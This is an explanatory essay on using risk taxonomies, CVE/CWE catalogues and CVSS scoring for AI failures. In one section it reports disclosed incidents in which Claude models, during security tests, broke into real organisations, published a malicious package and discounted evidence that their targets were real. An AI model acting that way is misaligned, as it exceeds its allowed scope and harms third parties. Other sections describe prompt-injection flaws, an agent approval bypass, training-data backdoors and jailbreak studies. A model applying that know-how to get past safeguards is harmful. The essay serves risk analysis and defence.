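# Risk taxonomies from cybersecurity, finance and enterprise risk applied to AI

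## What a risk taxonomy is, and four AI events to test one on

A risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories, often in levels, for sorting risks or loss events. Cybersecurity teams use taxonomies to catalogue weaknesses in software and attacks on it. Banks use them to record losses from failed processes, people and systems. Many companies keep a risk register, an inventory of things that could go wrong, and give each entry a category. Dozens of classifications cover artificial intelligence (AI). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 65 of them and found that they often conflict, even where they use the same words.

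Such categories have several uses. A manager who checks whether each kind of failure on a list could happen in their organisation will think of some they would otherwise miss. If staff record every loss under one of a fixed set of headings, the finance department can total the losses under each and see which are growing. The organisation can also make one department responsible for each heading before anything goes wrong. If two firms use the same headings, a supervisor or insurer can compare the firms. Legislators also need categories to define the systems or incidents they want to attach duties to.

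These uses have different requirements. Categories can overlap in a list for finding risks, where thinking of the same failure twice wastes only a minute, but not in a list for adding up losses, where the same money would be counted twice. A category that suits the engineers who must fix a fault can also be useless to the lawyer who must report it.

### Cause, event and impact

Much of the overlap in working lists of risks comes from mixing causes, events and impacts. For example, a bakery's freezer has a worn door seal. One night the freezer thaws, and in the morning the baker throws away $600 worth of dough. The cause is why something went wrong, in this case the worn seal. The event is what happened, which is the thaw. The impact is the harm and who bears it. Here, the bakery loses $600 and a customer has no wedding cake.

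Suppose the bakery's list of risks has the entries "poor maintenance", "equipment breakdown" and "spoiled stock". Poor maintenance is a cause, an equipment breakdown is an event and spoiled stock is an impact, so the thawed freezer fits every entry. The baker files it under equipment breakdown. The bookkeeper, who sees only the write-off, files it under spoiled stock. At the end of the year the records show two failures and $1,200 of losses, although the bakery had one failure and lost $600.

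Politano (2026), in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, an essay for risk managers in finance, argues that many AI risk registers make the same mistake by listing technical causes as events. One such cause is prompt injection, text in a language model's input that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not give. Suppose a bank runs an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, and an injected instruction leads it to make a payment. For Politano, the injection is the cause, the unauthorised payment is the event, and the lost money is the impact. If the bank places its control on the payment, it can stop an unauthorised one whatever the cause.

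Politano's counting rules follow from this. An incident may have several causes, but the firm assigns it one primary event, to avoid counting the loss twice, and lists every material impact. Engineers and security staff own the causes, the business lines that deploy the agent own the events, and senior management and the board decide how much risk the firm will accept.

The separation is hard to maintain. Politano needs extra rules for events that resemble each other, and one of them distinguishes "unauthorized execution" from "autonomous policy violation" by whether an outside adversary redirected the agent. That rule depends on the cause, so an investigator who does not yet know the cause cannot classify the event. In another of Politano's examples, a user gets past weak identity checks and an agent pays out a large refund. Politano classifies this as external fraud, though "unauthorized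 execution" seems to fit about as well, and the extra rules do not determine which applies. Both worked examples are invented, so the scheme still needs to be tested on real incidents.

Slattery and colleagues ran into a version of the problem when they tried to merge the existing AI classifications into one. Some grouped the causes of risks, in categories such as "Diffusion of responsibility". Others grouped hazards or harms, in narrower categories such as "Noisy Training Data". The researchers could not fit either kind into the other, so they built two taxonomies.

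### Exclusive categories, attributes and mappings

Risk managers often want categories that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive: every item fits exactly one category, and no item is left without one. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, gave this a formal statement:

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

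T is the taxonomy. Each D is a dimension, or one way items can differ, and the Cs are its possible characteristics. Each dimension must have at least two characteristics, and every item must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension.

Categories need to be mutually exclusive only within a dimension. The bakery can keep separate columns for causes, events and impacts, and give the thawed freezer an entry in each. Its mistake was to mix characteristics from different dimensions in one column. Adding "other" makes any list exhaustive, but users learn very little about the entries that end up there, which is a problem if they make up a third of the total.

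Some well-known categories were never meant to be exclusive. In cybersecurity, the three security properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a stranger reads a clinic's patient records, the clinic has lost confidentiality. If somebody changes a dosage in them, it has lost integrity, and if the staff cannot open them, it has lost availability. A single intruder can cause all three losses. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that can be used to break one of these properties, and an analyst describing its effects has to consider each property separately. The properties also don't identify who caused the loss, since a careless employee can expose the same records as a thief.

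An attribute, also called a flag, is a tag for a fact that cuts across the categories. Staff add tags to an event after they have classified it, and one event may have several or none. A bank might tag a loss "involves a supplier" and "involves AI" without changing its main category. Politano's causes could work as tags, since one incident can have several. Tags fit the definition by Nickerson and colleagues, because each tag is a dimension with the values yes and no. A bank can add its losses across exclusive categories to get the total, but if it adds them across tags, it counts losses with several tags more than once and omits losses with none.

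Firms that already have a taxonomy rarely want to replace it, so they may use a mapping, a table that shows which category in one taxonomy corresponds to which in another. A mapping can lose information. If one category in a bank's scheme corresponds to three in a regulator's, the bank can translate the regulator's records into its own terms but cannot reliably translate its own records back. Slattery and colleagues also found that terms such as "privacy" could have different meanings in different classifications, so categories with the same name may not correspond. Politano links technical causes to the events they may produce, which helps an engineer trace a failure but does not show which categories are equivalent.

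### What makes a taxonomy useful

Nickerson and colleagues doubted that anyone could define a best or correct taxonomy, and looked for a useful one instead. They proposed five criteria:

- It is concise. It has few enough dimensions and characteristics for a person to understand and apply.
- It is robust, with enough of them to tell the items apart.
- It is comprehensive. Users can classify every known item in the domain, or, on another reading, the taxonomy includes every dimension of interest.
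- It is extendible, so that users can add dimensions and characteristics when new kinds of item appear.
- It is explanatory. Someone who knows where an item sits in the taxonomy can tell what kind of thing it is without having every detail.

The researchers acknowledged that conciseness and robustness can conflict. A list with two categories is easy to learn but barely distinguishes one risk from another. Extendibility matters a great deal for AI, because a scheme from a few years ago may have no category for an agent that acts on its own over many hours.

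The five criteria are necessary, but the researchers did not think them sufficient. The only sufficient condition they could offer was that a taxonomy is useful if others use it, which they admitted was tautological. They thought sufficiency probably depends on the intended use. A taxonomy's designer should therefore start with the purpose its users have for it. In the researchers' example, computer buyers who care about processing power need categories based on processor speed and memory, while those who care about everyday use need categories based on the interface and how many programs can run at once. Similarly, a security engineer and an insurer can classify the same AI failure differently without either being wrong.

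Designers have often worked less carefully than this. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. They judged that 24 relied on the designers' intuition and noted that 30 did not identify a method.

Their own method has since spread to cybersecurity, where Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used it to build a taxonomy of the factors that influence how organisations respond to cyber incidents. They departed from the requirements to be concise and comprehensive so that the taxonomy would stay flexible and robust. They also added a test to the five criteria, requiring two separately completed taxonomies to agree well enough, on a standard measure that corrects for chance, before development could stop. They then compared their categories with seven academic frameworks and with guidance from the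 US standards institute NIST, which is the kind of work a mapping requires.

The added test is needed because, even if a taxonomy's designers consider it concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory, two assessors may still put the same incident in different places. The formal definition requires each item to have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, but it does not ensure that two people will pick the same one.

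### Four test events

Four documented events test a taxonomy in different ways. One involves an attacker, one an error without an attacker, one an AI system as the actor, and one a harm that no single event caused.

The data leak is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs. An attacker could have used it to obtain a user's emails, spreadsheets and chats without the user clicking on anything. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The repair took five months, including an attempted fix in April and the discovery of further problems in May, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025. Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers, and the public vulnerability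 record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation, so "leak" here describes what an attacker could have done. The case tests how a taxonomy deals with an attacker and whether it has a place for a dangerous weakness repaired before any known loss.

In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a wrong answer about bereavement fares. Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that month, was booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied for the refund, but did not get it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal dated 14 February 2024,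 found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

In the Moffatt case, Air Canada's chatbot made a false statement, a customer relied on it, and the company had to pay. Nobody attacked anything, and no system stopped working. Although the case is a common example of AI risk, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all, so an assessor deciding whether to tag the case "involves AI" has to guess.

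The "intruding agent" event is a set of incidents involving Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The testers had given each model a fictional target and told it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had also told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

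In four runs, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding the target was real. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

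By 9 September, the date of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, all in test environments from the same outside partner. A further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, is separate because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

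In its September assessment, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour fits what people intend. The models had described their surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic had largely taken this at face value. After closer study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. Both explanations come from Anthropic, which made the models and has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR.

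The stated cause of the incidents changed between July and September, although the account of what happened to the outside organisations did not. The incidents test how a taxonomy treats an AI system as the actor. No outside criminal directed the models, and no employee chose the real victims. But the testers had instructed the models to attack something, and human error had left them a way out of the test.

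The diffuse job effect has no incident report. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. However, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the November 2025 version, they reported a relative decline of 16% for the young workers.

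The economists combined measures of each occupation's exposure to AI with detailed employment records and compared the trends, according to Brookings, a think tank in Washington. The 19% is therefore a difference between groups of workers, which matters for how the result is classified. It does not identify any particular person who would have had a job without AI, and other changes that hit young people in the same occupations could explain part of it. The economists tried to rule some of these out, for example by controlling for shocks to individual firms and repeating the analysis without technology companies. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, points to other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, but Brookings considers research on AI and the labour market to be at an early stage.

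If the effect is real, it may be by far the largest harm of the four. It is also the hardest to enter in a risk register, because nobody can give the date it happened or name the system that failed. A firm that hired fewer graduates because of AI may have done what it planned and recorded a saving.

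## Software vulnerability catalogues: CVE and CWE

Of the four test events, only the data leak has an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public list of software flaws. CVE gives each flaw in a product an identifier, which for the leak is CVE-2025-32711. A companion catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the kinds of mistake behind such flaws. The US non-profit MITRE maintains both.

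A recent record shows how CVE and CWE work together. In October 2026 the software company GitLab published CVE-2026-96893, a record of a flaw that let a logged-in user insert text into the instructions of GitLab's AI agent and possibly make it run commands under someone else's name. GitLab listed the affected and fixed versions and cited CWE-1427, the weakness behind many prompt injections. The record appears in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a database that republishes both catalogues. A bank that runs GitLab can use the CVE number to check that it has installed the fix, and an engineer can use the CWE number to look for the same mistake in other programs.

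A CWE entry describes a type of cause, and a CVE record describes one instance of it in a product, which may never lead to an event. Speakers at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that CVE is a naming system. A record establishes that a flaw exists, but a company needs other information, such as severity scores and evidence of attacks, to decide which flaws to repair first.

### What a flaw needs to get a record

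The chipmaker NVIDIA summarises CVE policy as three requirements: there must be a product, the product must have a weakness, and the weakness must violate a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw can qualify before anyone has attacked the product or lost anything. Guidance from the CVE Program for AI companies, part of a 2026 pilot, adds that a flaw should not get a number if an attacker could reach it only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real security relevance. Even a minor flaw should get a record if it meets the criteria.

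Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities apply these criteria. Each describes which vulnerabilities it covers. Many are software vendors that assign numbers to flaws in their own products, as GitLab did, so a vendor can be the first to decide whether its own product has a vulnerability.

The criteria do not mention AI, and people who know them well have disagreed about how they apply to it. When the CVE Program's AI working group asked its members which AI cases should get a CVE number, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January. The notes do not describe the cases or give a measure of agreement.

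The CVE Program (2025) published the group's statement on AI-related vulnerabilities on 18 February. The group had planned posts that would interpret the existing rules, with case studies and clearer terms for a model and the system around it. It also drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in the code that loads a stored model, which can let a malicious file take over the computer. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

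Some AI cases are easy to classify under the three requirements. A shop's chatbot that shows one customer another customer's messages violates confidentiality, while one that recommends a bad pair of shoes violates none of them. A chatbot that a stranger has talked into writing insults is harder to classify. One assessor could say that integrity is intact because no stored data has changed. Another could reply that the stranger changed how the system behaves, which the integrity requirement should rule out.

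### Four weaknesses specific to AI

On 30 April 2026 MITRE released version 4.20 of CWE, with a new category numbered 1446. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has only four entries:

- CWE-1039: a system that recognises images, sounds or other complex data does not properly handle input that somebody has altered to make it recognise the wrong thing.
- CWE-1426: a product uses generative AI but does not adequately check the output against its security, content or privacy policy.
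- CWE-1427: a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell users' input from the developer's instructions.
- CWE-1434: the settings that control how a model generates output cause an "unacceptably high rate" of errors or unexpected results.

MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) shows that the release added no weaknesses to the existing 944, so all four were already in the catalogue. Its contribution on AI was to group existing weaknesses.

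MITRE also created category 1447, for ordinary software weaknesses that turn up in AI products, and put 16 entries in it. It also includes three of the four AI-specific weaknesses among those 16, including CWE-1427. This is odd, because MITRE defines the first category as weaknesses that apply uniquely to AI and the second as weaknesses that are common in products without AI. The overlap matters little to a developer browsing for things to check, but it affects counts. The two categories add up to 20 weaknesses, while MITRE's combined list, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, has 17.

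MITRE prohibits analysts from labelling a real flaw with category 1446. This follows from its general policy on categories, which it has discouraged as labels since 2019. It regards them as informal groupings, useful for navigation and for adding up data. The label "specific to AI" would not show an engineer what to repair, whereas CWE-1427 points to how the product builds its prompts.

As a result, nobody can find all the AI flaws in CVE by looking up a label. Searching by the four AI-specific weaknesses would miss most of them if MITRE is right that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from mistakes common to all kinds of software. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a system of AI agents to sort the records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. An "involves AI" attribute would make much of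 that work unnecessary.

CWE version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, kept the same four weaknesses in category 1446, though MITRE revised the entries for three of them. Across CWE, MITRE can now record that two weaknesses overlap and state which dimensions of a weakness an entry concerns, such as the behaviour or the resource involved. This brings CWE a little closer to the separate dimensions in the formal definition by Nickerson and colleagues. MITRE also renamed categories "groupings", because users had long confused them with "classes", its term for very abstract weaknesses.

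### Attack or weakness?

MITRE says in a note on the new category that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. Much of the recent research has studied the attacks.

In ordinary software, an attack is usually easy to separate from the weakness it exploits. Suppose a shop's website pastes whatever a visitor types in the search box into a database command, and a visitor types a command that deletes every order. The attack is typing that command, and the weakness is that the website pastes unchecked text into its own commands. A programmer can remove the weakness by sending the visitor's text to the database separately, as data.

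"Prompt injection" describes what the attacker does. In the full entry for CWE-1427, which GCVE republishes, MITRE calls it an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, whether through this weakness or another. The weakness is the way the product constructs its prompts. But MITRE also explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate and often cannot tell which are malicious. Application developers have no separate channel for the user's text that the model will reliably treat as data. MITRE therefore lists many stages at which the weakness can enter, from the product's design to the model's training and the configuration, so a successful injection does not by itself show who made the mistake.

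MITRE is less concerned than many AI researchers about the mixing of data and commands. It defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or training data. On this view, CWE does not need a new theory for AI, although analysts still have to choose a label.

MITRE says that CWE-1427 might be the wrong entry if the malicious text comes from an untrusted third-party source, as in indirect prompt injection, or if the attacker is jailbreaking the model (getting it to break its own rules), but it does not say which entry to use instead. In October 2026 the security firm VulnCheck published a record for MoviePilot, an open-source media program. Attackers could hide instructions in web pages or download descriptions, and the program's AI agent might then run commands on the user's computer. VulnCheck labelled the flaw CWE-1427, even though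 this is indirect injection. Its title also called the flaw "command injection", the common name for CWE-77, a broader weakness that includes CWE-1427 as a subtype.

Amazon used CWE-1427 for a flaw that let a crafted prompt bypass human approval of an agent's code. CWE-862, "Missing authorization", seems to fit about as well. A second assessor could defend a different label for either record.

By mid-October 2026, nearly two years after MITRE introduced CWE-1427, only 19 CVE records cited it, in a catalogue that receives tens of thousands of records a year. This count is probably a poor guide to how common prompt injection is, because analysts may have put other cases under CWE-77 or given them no label. MITRE staff have said that choosing an overly broad entry is a common problem, and have advised analysts to label the underlying weakness and not just its impact.

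### Can a model have a vulnerability?

GitLab, MoviePilot and Amazon's tool are software that uses a model. People disagree about whether a model itself, the file of numbers that training produces, should get a CVE record. NVIDIA's post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it almost never should.

NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is usually doing what it was built to do, applying its parameters to an input. An attacker who can send unlimited queries may be able to copy the model or recover some of its training data, and one who slightly alters a picture of a stop sign may get the model to classify it as a speed limit sign. All models are open to such attacks, so a CVE record for one of them would only repeat what is already known. The fault that can be fixed is in the application that allowed unlimited queries or did not filter the output. NVIDIA compares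 this to a database that runs a malicious query as designed, where the fault is in the program that passed the query on.

It proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a record, and NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to the model that an identifier would help users find and fix it.

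NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data. An attacker can add training examples that make the finished model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input. The flaw is then in a particular file, and anyone who knows the trigger can reproduce it. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE record, but thinks checking where data and models come from would often work better.

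NVIDIA publishes both models and the software that runs them, and its rule would exempt its own models from CVE records but not its software. The CVE working group's emphasis on applications gives the argument some support from outside the company.

Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), by contrast, argue in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* that CVE and CWE suit static flaws in code but miss those that come from training data or a model's behaviour. They propose a separate database with its own identifiers and list of weaknesses, and 15 fields for each record, including details of the model and the root cause.

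Their sample record concerns an attack that reveals whether a person's data was used to train a model. That fact alone is sensitive if the model was trained on data from patients of an HIV clinic. The attacker trains imitations of the model, learns how their output differs between their training data and other data, and looks for the same difference in the target model's output. The researchers trace the flaw to services that return a full, precise list of probabilities with each answer. They suggest returning only the most likely answers, rounding the numbers, or adding noise during training.

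The first two remedies change what the service returns without changing the model, as NVIDIA would recommend. The third changes the model. The example therefore supports a record for the service at least as well as one for the model, but it also shows that the model itself can be repaired.

NVIDIA's claim that attacks common to all models do not merit CVE records is too broad. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits the way processors guess a program's next steps. It affected Intel, AMD and Arm chips that were working as designed, but it still has CVE records, and they helped companies track which systems had protections.

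The exception for poisoned data is hard to reconcile with this reasoning, because a poisoned model also applies its parameters exactly as trained. If that rules out a CVE record for a model that leaks private data, it should rule one out for a poisoned model too. The poisoned model differs in that its flaw is specific, reproducible and fixed by replacing the file, but other flaws could meet the same conditions. For example, one version of a model might give out a real person's phone number whenever a user types a certain phrase, while the next version does not. Users would know from a record for the first version exactly what to replace.

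Statistical flaws are harder to catalogue. Suppose a model obeys an injected instruction in 8 of 100 trials, and its successor in 1 of 100. A CVE record normally lists affected and repaired versions, but neither of these models is free of the flaw. A tendency shared by all models can be treated as a discrete, fixable flaw only once people have agreed on a test and a limit. With a limit of 5 in 100, for example, the older version would be affected and the newer one repaired. CWE-1434 already depends on such a limit, since it refers to an unacceptable rate of errors, but its definition gives no number.

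The same problem appears in one of MITRE's examples for CWE-1427, in which an AI agent reveals a secret code from its instructions to a user who asks for it. The developer adds an instruction to refuse. MITRE says this reduces the risk, but warns that because the model's output varies, only thorough testing and continuous monitoring could confirm that the behaviour is gone. It then suggests removing the secret from the instructions, which stops the leak completely and is a repair to the application. For this reason, NVIDIA's rule is a good default, even though its argument does not show that models cannot have vulnerabilities.

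A separate database would need the same agreement on tests and limits, and one flaw could end up with two identifiers. In the MoviePilot case, for example, hidden text misleads a model, and an ordinary program then runs a dangerous command, so the flaw would fit both catalogues.

### Fewer details from the National Vulnerability Database

The US standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which copies CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST calls this enrichment. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer aim to enrich every record. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST could not keep up, even though it had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year.

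NIST now prioritises flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact. It still lists the others but does not schedule them for enrichment, and it treats its backlog of records from before March 2026 the same way. Users can request enrichment of a particular record by email. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the organisation that submitted the record has provided one.

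AI tools are probably adding to the workload. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum described a growing number of AI-assisted reports, including many duplicates and false findings.

The change makes the numbering authority's description more important for AI products. A small open-source agent tool seems unlikely to qualify for priority, so its users may get only the details supplied with its record. The change also removes a check on consistency, because for most new records people will no longer be able to compare NIST's score with the vendor's.

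### Where the four events land

The data leak, EchoLeak, fits CVE well because Microsoft 365 Copilot is a product, an attacker could have read private data through it, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. No victim is known, but CVE does not require one. The CWE label is less certain. CWE-1427 is the obvious choice, and GitLab used it for an earlier flaw, CVE-2024-3303, through which prompt injection could expose the contents of private issues. But EchoLeak's malicious instructions came in an email from an outsider, which makes it indirect injection, and MITRE warns that such cases may need another entry. An assessor could also choose CWE-77, or CWE-1426 if they attributed the leak to Copilot's failure to check its output.

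The wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot would not get a CVE record, because no data leaked, the correct policy stayed unaltered on the website, and the chatbot remained available. CWE is a closer fit. If the chatbot used generative AI, CWE-1426 could describe the airline's failure to check the chatbot's answers against its policy. CWE-1434 would require evidence of a high error rate, which a single wrong answer does not provide. Since nobody established what kind of chatbot it was, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether either entry applies.

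The catalogues could cover the case of the intruding agent only in parts. If a Claude model got into a company through an unknown flaw in a commercial product, that flaw could receive a CVE record, but the record would describe the victim's software. The open internet connection in the test environment resembles CWE-250, "execution with unnecessary privileges", which MITRE also calls "excessive agency". Anthropic came to see the central problem as the model discounting evidence that its targets were real and carrying on, and neither catalogue has an entry for that. The alternative from Fazelnia and colleagues would not help much, because the AI system is the thing under attack in all four of its classes of weakness. These are poor validation, poor data handling, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead, and missing privacy safeguards.

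AI's diffuse effect on jobs does not fit in either CVE or CWE, because no product is flawed and the AI systems involved may have maintained confidentiality, integrity and availability.

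## Severity scores and loss estimates for attacks on AI

After looking up a flaw by its CVE number, many companies decide how soon to repair it based on its score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident-response teams, owns the system. It released version 4.0 in November 2023, but most of the research on AI and on scoring disagreements uses version 3.1.

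FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* rates scores up to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or above as Critical. Vendors usually publish only the base score, which describes the flaw itself and assumes a reasonable worst case. Users can adjust it for their own systems and for whether attack code or a fix exists. CVSS leaves out the money a breach would cost and the number of customers it would affect, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

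### How the base score works

An analyst chooses one value for each of eight metrics. Four of them describe how easily an attacker could use the flaw, and three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, is "changed" if the damage spreads to something outside the access controls that govern the flawed component. The other seven have these numerical values:

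| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.50 if scope is changed) |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) or availability (A) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

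The analyst first calculates:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

ISS stands for impact sub-score. If scope is unchanged, the remaining steps are:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Base score = Roundup(minimum of Impact + Exploitability and 10)

If scope is changed, they are:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

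Base score = Roundup(minimum of 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) and 10)

Roundup means rounding up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. In both cases, the base score is 0 if Impact is 0 or less. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formula.

For example, a flaw might let anyone on the internet read all the data in a system without logging in. If the attack is simple and no other user has to do anything, Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. Confidentiality loss is high and there is no loss of integrity or availability, so ISS is 0.56 and Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The sum is 7.482, which rounds up to a score of 7.5, or High.

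An assessor could also score a chatbot that gives a customer a wrong answer, as Air Canada's did. Anybody can reach the chatbot, so the assessor might give it the same Exploitability of 3.887. If the assessor finds no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, Impact and the overall score are both 0. If the assessor counts the false answer as a low loss of integrity, ISS is 0.22 and Impact is 1.412. Impact and Exploitability then add up to 5.299, which rounds up to a score of 5.3, or Medium.

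The assessments that produce 0.0 and 5.3 differ only in whether the assessor finds a loss of integrity. That loss itself adds 1.4 points. The other 3.9 come from Exploitability, which the score includes only if the assessor finds some impact.

FIRST's wording gives some support to both scores. FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", and the chatbot's answer was false. But it describes a low loss as one where modification of data is possible, and nobody modified the airline's policy. The score of 0.0 seems easier to defend, because the metrics describe what an attacker needs, and this case had no attacker. An assessor who treats the customer as a user who has to take part would get a third score, 4.3.

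An assessor who treats EchoLeak as a simple data exposure would score it 7.5. If the assessor decides that scope changed, because Copilot could reach data held by other programs, the score would be 8.6. Adding a low integrity loss would raise it to 9.3, or Critical.

The decimals suggest more precision than the method has. A committee at FIRST sorted real flaws into severity bands, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those bands, accepting deviations of up to 0.5. Complaints about what the score omits predate the current interest in AI. When version 3.1 came out, SecurityWeek reported that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long argued that the score could mislead. That version lets an industry add its own metrics, such as safety or privacy, to the official ones.

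### Scoring 56 attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether such systems can rank attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, mostly from research papers, with eight of each of seven kinds. Two kinds were jailbreaks, with and without access to the model's internals. The others were prompt injection, inputs altered to escape detection, extraction of data, inference about what was in the training data, and poisoning. The researchers scored every attack with four systems:

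- CVSS 3.1.
- DREAD, originally from Microsoft, which averages ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- The OWASP Risk Rating, which multiplies likelihood by impact, using 15 factors. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that leads to a priority, from "defer" to "immediate", instead of a number.

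GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI assigned the ratings. The researchers averaged the answers, checked the reasoning and questioned a model when they thought it had made a mistake. They considered scoring by human experts too slow.

Many factors barely varied. The CVSS attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 had a proof of concept in SSVC. In DREAD, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for damage was below 10% in five of the seven groups. Reproducibility varied more, reaching 21% among prompt injections. All 16 extraction and inference attacks had a CVSS score of either 6.8 or 8.6, depending on the attack's complexity. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing systems are inadequate for these attacks and called for measures of lost trust, misinformation and how often attacks succeed.

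The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Attacks from research papers nearly always have a proof of concept, so the lack of variation in that factor comes from the sample. Averaging three ratings also reduces variation. The researchers mostly analysed single factors within groups of similar attacks, but the final scores could still differ a lot. For example, CVSS scores for poisoning ranged from 5.3 to 9.3, which covers three severity bands.

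Using AI systems as raters is another problem. When tested on nine older CVE records that people had already scored, the systems matched all the CVSS values for seven records, but all the SSVC values for only one. The records were public, so the models may have seen the correct CVSS values in training.

The researchers also influenced some of the ratings. GPT-4o at first rated jailbreaks that use a model's internals as causing no integrity loss, but changed its rating after a leading question. When it gave two attacks identical ratings under the OWASP system, the researchers asked for "distinct evaluations", and it gave different ratings. They should not have asked for this, because the study measures how much scores vary.

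The ratings do show how hard it is to apply the three security properties to a language model. In CVSS, PAIR, an automated jailbreak, was rated as causing a low loss of confidentiality and a high loss of integrity. Its OWASP Risk Rating was almost the reverse, with 8 out of 10 for confidentiality and 1 for integrity. Swapping the two CVSS values would leave the score at 8.2 because the formula weights the properties equally, so two assessors can agree on a score while disagreeing about what the attack did.

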